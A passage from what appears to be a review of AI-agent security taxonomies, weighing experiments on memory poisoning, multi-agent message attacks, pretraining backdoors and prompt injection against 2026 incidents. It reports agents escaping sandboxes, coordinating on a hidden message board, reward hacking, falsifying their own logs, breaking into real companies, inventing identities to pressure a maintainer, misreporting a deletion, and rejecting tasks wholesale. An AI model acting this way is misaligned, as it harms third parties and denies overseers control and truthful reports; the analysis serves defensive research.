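A single success rate also does not show which phase failed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tests the phases separately. It checks the agent's memory for the hostile instruction or a paraphrase after the first session, then tests retrieval in a second session. Suppose one agent stores half of the hostile entries and acts on 80% of those, while another stores 80% and acts on half of those. Both have a success rate of 40%, but the first mainly needs a check on what it retrieves and the second a check on what it stores.

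*AgentLAB*'s overall rate for GPT-5.1 needs correcting. The paper gives 69.9%, but the model's five rates average 60.2%, and the overall rates for the other five models are plain averages.

Research on this kind of attack goes back at least to AgentPoison (2024). *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says AgentPoison placed a small set of hostile examples in an agent's long-term memory or document store, where they could trigger harmful behaviour later. The attacker in *AgentLAB* doesn't need access to the store, because the agent writes the hostile entry itself.

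### Why chains of agents can be both weak and strong

Two experiments on groups of agents seem to give conflicting results about the safety of chains, in which each agent communicates only with its neighbours. He, Lin and colleagues (2025) test the Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM) attack in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* and find chains especially vulnerable. Liu and colleagues measure leaks of private information in their experiment, MAMA, and find that chains are often among the safer layouts.

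| | He and colleagues (AiTM) | Liu and colleagues (MAMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Rewrites the messages that one agent receives | Is one of the agents and asks the others questions |
| Aim | Make the group give a preset answer or refuse | Collect private facts that only one agent holds |
| Models | Mostly GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| Cases | Biology and physics questions, plus sets of 164 and 974 programming problems | 25 tasks with 104 invented private items, for groups of 4, 5 and 6 agents |
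| Success | The group's output contains the preset behaviour or a refusal | The attacker's final message contains or implies a private item |
| Result for chains | Highest attack success in 12 of 16 comparisons with other layouts | Lowest leakage in 5 of 12 comparisons, second-highest in 2 |

In one of the two software frameworks in the AiTM study, an attacker trying to get a preset wrong answer to biology questions succeeded 93.1% of the time in a chain and 43.9% in a complete network, where every agent can message every other. In MAMA, the attacker did better in the complete network. With six Llama agents, it recovered 25.3% of the private items there, compared with 13.0% in a chain.

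Both results occur because a chain gives messages only one route. In AiTM's one-way chain of three agents, the attacker rewrites what the second agent reads, so the third agent, which gives the final answer, never receives the first agent's original message. In the complete network, other agents have the original message and can contradict the altered version.

MAMA's chain runs in both directions, but a secret reaches the attacker only if every agent in between repeats it. With the secret at one end of the six-agent chain, leakage was 21.8% when the attacker was next to the agent holding it. It fell to 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3% with each step the attacker moved towards the other end. Having only one route therefore hinders an attacker who has to wait for information to arrive, although it helps one who controls the route.

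AiTM's attacker also has to change the group's final answer, which every agent in the chain helps to produce, while MAMA's attacker needs one particular fact that the other agents have no reason to pass on.

The chain leaked less on average because it had more distant pairs of agents. When the attacker and the agent with the secret were neighbours, leakage in the Llama chain reached about 27%, much the same as in the complete network. The ranking of the layouts by leakage varied more for the two GPT-4o models, whose leakage rates were mostly below 7%.

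The attacker's position also matters in AiTM. In the complete network, the attack's success rate on the biology questions was 43.9% when it rewrote messages to the second agent to speak and 95.3% when it rewrote messages to the third, slightly above the rate for the chain. In a tree, attacking a parent agent instead of one of its children raised the success rate from 40.7% to 67.4%.

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems of agents that write software together. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attacks succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent was targeted. In ChatDev, the attacks always failed against two of the four roles and succeeded between 45% and 70% of the time against the other two. The researchers attribute the failures to ChatDev's rules about the goal and output of each phase, which left those two agents little room to pass on anything else.

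A reader could not predict any of this from a component label, because the parts are the same in every layout and the attack always travels in messages between agents. An autonomy level would not help either, because rearranging the agents doesn't make them more independent or more capable. Even the architecture label in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* would identify the layout as a pipeline but not give the attacker's position or the direction of the messages.

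This supports the complaint in *From Thinker to Society* that autonomy-level taxonomies don't adequately cover groups of agents. But it also counts against the paper's own tiers, because every layout in both experiments would fall in the collective tier. The paper's discussion of network shape is more useful here than that tier.

Both experiments use small groups and models that companies have since replaced, so the exact rates may well have changed. The advantage an attacker gains from controlling the only route should depend less on the model.

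### Backdoors that last through training

Lifecycle taxonomies are best at connecting harm during use with a much earlier cause, and backdoor experiments test that connection. BadAgent, one of the first such experiments on agents, poisoned the fine-tuning data for three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the backdoors worked more than 85% of the time and generally withstood further fine-tuning on clean data. But BadAgent's main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, which few outsiders could do.

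Later work looks at more points of entry. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats a developer's choice of base model and collection of training examples as separate opportunities for attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues targeted an earlier stage by poisoning only the pre-training text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

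Each test used about 1,000 new prompts. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. They tried ordinary triggers, which are text that appears naturally in the target's own requests, and rare triggers, which are unusual strings that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads.

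The largest model's final success rate was 92.7% with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without a trigger and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a company that checked only normal performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

The backdoor also stayed mostly hidden just after pre-training, the stage where it entered. The attack's success rate was low then because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The rate rose to 92.0% after the first round of fine-tuning and hardly changed over the next two rounds. Testing only the base model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

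The experiment strongly supports recording when a flaw enters. But the lifecycle stages don't explain the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. Both backdoors entered during pre-training and acted during use, so they would have the same label. The difference lies in the trigger, which depends on what the agent reads while running. To that extent, the experiment also supports the criticism that lifecycle taxonomies leave out too much of what happens at run time.

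Hu and colleagues suggest controlling the sources of training data better, but consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. The best stage for a defence may therefore be far from the one where the flaw entered.

A success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7% over 32 attempts, if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. Hu and colleagues report single-attempt rates separately, but they argue that an attacker gets many tries once an agent is in use. They count commands the agent wrote, not damage to a computer, although an AI judge rated 98.5% of the commands from the ordinary trigger as capable of running as intended.

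The attack success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the next and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but results from three small models aren't enough to show whether this is true.

### Measuring security and usefulness together

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests two attributes together. Researchers can record whether an agent finishes its user's task and whether it also carries out an attacker's task. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments, and the original version combined these with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. An attack counts as successful if the simulated environment shows that the attacker's goal has been met, so the effect is verified, but only in simulation.

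The results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. *AgentLAB* repeated AgentDojo's standard attack and found that it worked 62.5% of the time against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but only 2.1% against GPT-5.1 and never against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Newer models still vary in how vulnerable they are. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), the standard attack succeeded against Gemma 4 in 11.7% of 664 cases overall and in half of the cases in the banking environment. A method that reads and adjusts the model's internal state before each action reduced the overall rate to 5.7%.

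Keeping the attack success rate low can also make an agent much less useful. *Conartist* found that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, completed only 41.67% of its users' tasks in tests that included attacks. Under the most obvious attacks, it completed none, because it tended to reject suspicious screens outright. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working could therefore use an attack that the agent was sure to notice, though someone who looked only at security would probably approve of the agent's caution.

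*ROPE* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in defences. It tests them in AgentDojo's environments, using *AgentLAB*'s method of spreading an attack over several steps. Two defences, DRIFT and Progent, let through 25.4% and 15.1% of attacks on an agent using the model Qwen3-235B. *ROPE*'s own defence stopped every attack on that agent, but the agent then completed only 47.2% of its tasks. With the other defences that stopped every attack, it completed at most 15.5%. The agent might have failed some of the remaining tasks even without a defence.

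These results support part of the complaint that attributes break up chains of cause and effect. Rejecting a suspicious screen improves security but harms availability, and separate scores wouldn't show that the same action caused both effects. They also wouldn't show how often an agent was both safe and useful. If an agent resisted the attack in 90% of its runs and completed its task in 60%, it did both in between 50% and 60% of them. Researchers can avoid this problem and still use attributes by reporting the two results together for each run.

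### Experiments that vary autonomy

Autonomy-level taxonomies assume that risks change, and usually grow, as an agent acts more independently. Testing this requires changing only the agent's independence while keeping the model and the attack the same, which few experiments do. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compares three levels of autonomy, but it measures users' trust and privacy concerns and does not test attacks on the agent.

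The closest test is in *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Many coding agents remember a user's approval and apply it to later actions, sometimes in later sessions. The experiment runs each attack twice with the same model, task and hostile content, once on an agent with no stored approvals and once on an agent that has collected approvals during harmless work.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that stored approvals raised attack success by up to 35.1 percentage points across 508 AgentDojo cases and six families of models, including Claude Sonnet 5. The average increase was 24.9 points in 55 further cases with three real coding agents (Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose). The researchers attributed a success to stored approvals only if the harmful effect occurred, the agent did not ask again, and an old approval was the reason. This is good evidence that removing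 an approval step can make the same agent more dangerous. Of the four classifications, only Feng and colleagues' user roles might reflect the removal of that step.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. All saw the same day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action, another relied on automatic review by a model, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The comparison between the groups depends on what a person would have done if the agent had asked.

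The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The 35 people with standing rules let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60%), which implies that those who judged every action let through about 40%. People had personally approved 133 of the 148.

Yan's experiment had no outside attacker, and the three designs differed in several ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. But it does show that an approval step may provide much less control than its place in a taxonomy suggests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise says that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than its stated one. It recommends testing whether reviewers notice deliberate errors in proposals. *Approve What, Exactly?* studies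 attacks on the approval step, but it uses simulated people and AI approvers, so it can't show how a tired employee would behave.

Permissions can also limit harm without involving a person. *APort Vault* compared payment agents with and without a separate layer of software that enforces payment rules. It recorded no unpermitted transfers in 69,297 cases with the layer, and the layer had a larger effect than any other factor it varied. The benchmark uses the Open Agent Passport and also demonstrates that system's value, so an independent test would be useful. An agent that works without human approval may still be safer than a supervised one if the software around it blocks dangerous actions.

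Task length is another rough measure of independence, since an agent on a long task usually does more between instructions. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared 12 short coding tasks with 10 medium and 10 long ones, using the same seven kinds of harmful goal. Attacks succeeded more often on the shorter tasks, so longer tasks do not always carry more risk. At every task length, hostile text worked better in documentation than in code or data files.

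In *AgentLAB*, attacks became more successful as the attacker got more turns. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of task injection rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five. This does not necessarily contradict *Where You Inject Matters*, which lengthened the harmless work around the attack rather than the attack itself. An autonomy level based on task length would not distinguish longer attacks from longer harmless work.

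The central claim of autonomy-level taxonomies has been little tested. These experiments vary stored approvals, kinds of supervision, enforcement or task length, but none tests attacks on the same agent at every level of a taxonomy. Feng and colleagues describe how a single research agent would work at each of their five levels. Researchers could build those five versions, give them the same tools and hostile documents, and have real people act as users. By recording verified effects, they could find out whether harm rises steadily with each level or jumps at the point where people stop reading what they approve.

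## Incidents, deployed agents and practitioner lists

An attacker planned most of the attacks in these experiments, but several of the best-documented incidents of 2026 involved no outside attacker. The agents caused harm while working on tasks from their own developers or users. These incidents are therefore a hard test for taxonomies that researchers designed largely with attackers in mind.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

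In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and bring back secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and left out many of the safeguards in its products to see the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in this test, away from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

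OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, with some help from agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

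The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one employee of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

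Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they got the flags. It didn't, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

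Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, though it also describes them as preoccupied with the scorer. The difference matters for defence because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that is trying to learn how it will be graded.

### Classifying a crowd of agents

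A lifecycle list that runs from data to training to deployment has no category for this harm, because the agents were still in testing and OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack. The software lifecycle proposed by Chen and colleagues includes a testing stage, which could easily be added to the list.

Asking when the behaviour began is more useful than labelling the incident "testing", which would probably lead an engineer only to build a stronger sandbox. OpenAI reviewed its earlier training runs and found that an agent had left a note for other agents on 12 May. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting systems outside their task. This kind of probing and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication both became more common during one run that contributed to the research model. An engineer who traced the incident back to training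 would also change what the developers reward.

Outsiders have checked the link to training least. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents. The link therefore rests on OpenAI's own analysis, and OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether such behaviour results from particular training runs.

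The attribute labels are easy to assign but don't explain much. Hugging Face lost confidentiality, and OpenAI lost availability on 4 July, when heavy use by agents brought down an internal software store. Accountability also suffered, because agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Mostafavi's division between security and safety is hard to apply here, because the break-in was a security failure for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI, whose own system caused unintended harm.

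A component diagram drawn before the test would have shown many agents with no connections between them. The agents connected themselves by using the software store as a message board. Deng and colleagues have headings for the environment and for other agents, and both apply, but an analyst would have thought of the second only after learning about the message board. Component taxonomies start from the connections that designers intended, which did not include the ones that mattered most in this test.

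Zhang and colleagues' tiers describe the event better than any other label. The agents started in the executional tier, as individuals with tools, and within hours some had moved into the collective tier, dividing up work and developing rules for coordinating it. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Su and colleagues' levels fit the event less well, since one of their tables reserves collusion for level 5, which is still hypothetical.

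One exchange also shows that a label based on the user's role can miss who gave an approval. An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it judged this to be outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. The approval came from an agent with no authority to give it, though the exchange superficially resembles level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, where the agent waits for approval before an important step. Other agents saw the same board and refused to take part.

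### A diagnosis that changed in six weeks

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left a connection open.

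The three incidents ended differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from a security company to get into more of that company's systems.
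- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). That puts the fault in the environment, a category in which Deng and colleagues include developers' test systems. In lifecycle terms, the fault arose when people set up the test, a step that the surveys by Wang and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues omit. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, likewise attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

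On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributed the incidents to recklessness in the models and to biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but its main label for the same three original incidents changed from the environment to the agent's reasoning.

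The revision came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its repeated statements that it was in a simulation therefore poorly explained its actions.

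This closely resembles the test that Mostafavi recommends for explainability. An attribute list that included explainability could have led Anthropic to ask the right question in July, when it largely accepted the model's stated beliefs. Anthropic now says it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on attacking in most reruns, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck. Classifying them by autonomy level would not separate these cases, because all three models worked for many hours without a person approving their actions.

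Tracing Mythos 5's biased reasoning back to training helped Anthropic less than this approach had helped OpenAI. Anthropic's researchers found no single root cause, and examples of the reasoning did not become more common over the training runs they examined. Adding more alignment exercises to training did reduce it.

Mythos 5's behaviour in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is harder to blame on the set-up, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though the attack failed.

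In reruns from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The conditions were similar, so differences between the models probably explain most of the gap. AISI also found that Mythos 5 often continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It behaved better in Anthropic's reruns, where it stopped when given unambiguous evidence, but the two sets of tests started from different incidents.

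### OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

OpenClaw is a free agent platform that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and messaging accounts. It appeared in late 2025, and by the end of February 2026 more than 200,000 GitHub users had starred it. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, sort its risks into three layers:

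- AI and cognitive security covers what the model understands, remembers and decides.
- Software and execution security covers tools, add-on skills and the agent's isolation from the rest of the computer.
- Information and system security covers logins, permissions and stored data.

This is essentially a component taxonomy with three very large components. It usefully separates problems peculiar to language models from ordinary software problems. For example, one flaw let attackers steal a user's login token after the user clicked a malicious link, and then run commands on the user's computer. A conventional security team could fix that without knowing anything about language models. Hidden instructions in a web page are different because they work through the model itself.

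Ying and colleagues match risks to OpenClaw in a table with eight entries of different kinds. Malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace are attacks. Storing passwords unencrypted and running the agent with all its user's privileges are flaws. The deletion of a user's entire inbox is a failure. The 1994 classification of operating-system flaws drew criticism for a similar mixture.

The inbox deletion involved no attacker. The user had told the agent not to delete any emails, but while the agent was processing a very long thread, the software compressed the model's input to save space and dropped the instruction. Ying and colleagues put this in the cognitive layer because the model lost a safety rule. The software layer seems at least as good a place for it, because the rule existed only as a sentence in the model's input. If the email tool had refused to delete anything without confirmation,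 the instruction could have been lost without harm.

Ying and colleagues call their three layers orthogonal, which normally means that they vary independently. If they do, an incident could have a label in each layer, one for the lost instruction and another for the tool's unrestricted power to delete, but their table lists each problem in only one place.

The four common taxonomies would label the three cases roughly like this:

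| Taxonomy | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's test incidents | OpenClaw inbox deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Behaviour developed in training; harm in testing | Open connection left during test set-up; harm in testing | Use; instruction lost during the run |
| Attribute | Confidentiality, availability, accountability | Confidentiality, explainability | Availability |
| Component | Environment, reasoning, other agents | Environment, and later reasoning | Memory or email tool |
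| Autonomy level | Separate agents that formed a group | Single agents with nobody approving actions | Single agent able to delete emails unapproved |

The lifecycle taxonomy was the most useful for finding the causes of the Hugging Face intrusion, provided that it includes a testing stage and investigators also look at earlier stages. For Anthropic's incidents, explainability was the most informative label because it separated what the models said from what drove their actions. The component taxonomy was the most useful for OpenClaw because it shows directly what to repair. Three cases are too few to establish a general ranking, especially since two of them come from security tests.

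### Does autonomy belong to an agent or to a run?

Chen and colleagues list 16 agent systems that are in use or close to it, including Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and several from Chinese companies. All 16 can take privileged actions on a computer or in the cloud, and 15 at least partly allow outsiders to add tools. Their table has no column for whether a person approves the agent's actions, though for many products a single entry would mean little because users can change the approval settings.

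The Hugging Face investigation shows that the same model can behave very differently in different set-ups. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. When the model ran with the standing instructions and control software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate of such attacks could fall below 1% of the rate in the simpler research set-up. The result is preliminary and OpenAI is describing its own product, but even a much smaller difference would make a single rating for the model misleading.

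Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to find the message board and use it. They had no additional permissions, but they had more time to look for a way around the restrictions.

All this suggests that autonomy is a property of a particular run more than of a model or a product. Feng and colleagues partly allow for this, because their proposed certificate covers an agent's prompts, tools and environment as well as its model. But the agents in ExploitGym gained internet access and collaborators after they started, so a certificate issued beforehand would have described the isolated agents that OpenAI thought it was running. Investigators would need to record both the autonomy the developer allowed and the autonomy the agent actually obtained.

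Even a correct autonomy level doesn't show whose purposes an agent serves. Chen and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that reportedly used Claude Code in September 2025 to spy on about thirty targets, with the agent carrying out most steps by itself. The agent's high autonomy saved the attackers a lot of work, but a component taxonomy might find nothing broken in it, because it was doing what its users wanted.

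### What Cisco changed in its list

Security teams often work from lists maintained by companies and professional bodies rather than from academic surveys. Cisco published the second version of its AI security taxonomy nine months after the first. The taxonomy sorts risks first by "objective", such as hijacking an agent's goal, and then by technique and subtechnique. This is a fifth way to classify risks, based on what the attack or failure is directed at.

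Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes two main changes. The first version had separate objectives for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Cisco found that researchers would probably disagree about how to classify the hardest cases, and that the overlap made its labels and automatic detectors less reliable. The new version puts both under Goal Hijacking and records the source of the hostile input at a lower level. Whether people can apply a classification consistently was one of the tests that Howard and Longstaff proposed in 1998.

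The second change is a new objective, Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go wrong without an identifiable instruction from outside. It has three techniques:

- Excessive Agency: the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a resource outside its task.
- Goal Drift: the agent adds unauthorised work, substitutes another goal, or gradually loses its constraints during a long session.
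- Reward Hacking: the agent produces the appearance of success, for example by manipulating the measure that people use to judge it.

The objective classifies failures by whether something outside the agent caused them. This distinction helps defenders because a filter on incoming documents can't stop an agent that misbehaves without any hostile document. The objective contains no autonomy levels, though its name might suggest them.

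Cisco classifies the Hugging Face intrusion as reward hacking combined with excessive agency. Both labels fit, but neither covers the agents' influence on each other. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from each other. The last is hard to place in Cisco's scheme. If a tool result or a poisoned document gives an agent a new goal, Cisco calls it Goal Hijacking. A message from another agent is also an outside instruction, so the same incident may need two labels, Goal Hijacking for the agent that obeyed "GO" and excessive agency for the agent that sent it.

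The OpenClaw inbox deletion is also hard to classify. Cisco cites a similar case from July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco calls this Excessive Agency because the agent ignored an instruction to stop. OpenClaw's agent also did what its user had forbidden, but it had lost the instruction during a long task, which sounds more like Goal Drift. Knowing only that the emails were gone would not be enough to choose between the two labels.

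To make such choices more consistent, Cisco has written detailed specifications for its categories, with examples on both sides of each boundary. Under these specifications, the classifier judges the whole run instead of a single message, and treats a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself more leniently than one that leads to harm. It doesn't count as self-correction if a person has to intervene. Anthropic's research model, which stopped only after breaking into a company's application, would probably not qualify for the more lenient treatment. Undoing the damage may remove a label for the outcome, but the record of the unauthorised action remains.

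Cisco expects AI models to apply these specifications because no human annotator could remember all the details. It reports no figures on how well the models agree with each other or with people. Anthropic's tests give some reason for caution, because one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

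### How the incidents came to light

Neither company's routine monitoring stopped these incidents in time. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

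Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January 2026, and the company found it in August. Its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that Anthropic began its first review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

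Published cases are therefore a poor guide to which categories of failure are common. These two companies keep full records of their tests, had a strong reason to search them in July, and chose to publish what they found. The published cases may overrepresent failures in testing and failures that an AI reviewer can recognise in a transcript.

Outside investigators depend on the companies too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions.

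Anthropic has since agreed to a longer investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers will be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. With that access, they could check whether the September diagnosis is any more reliable than July's.
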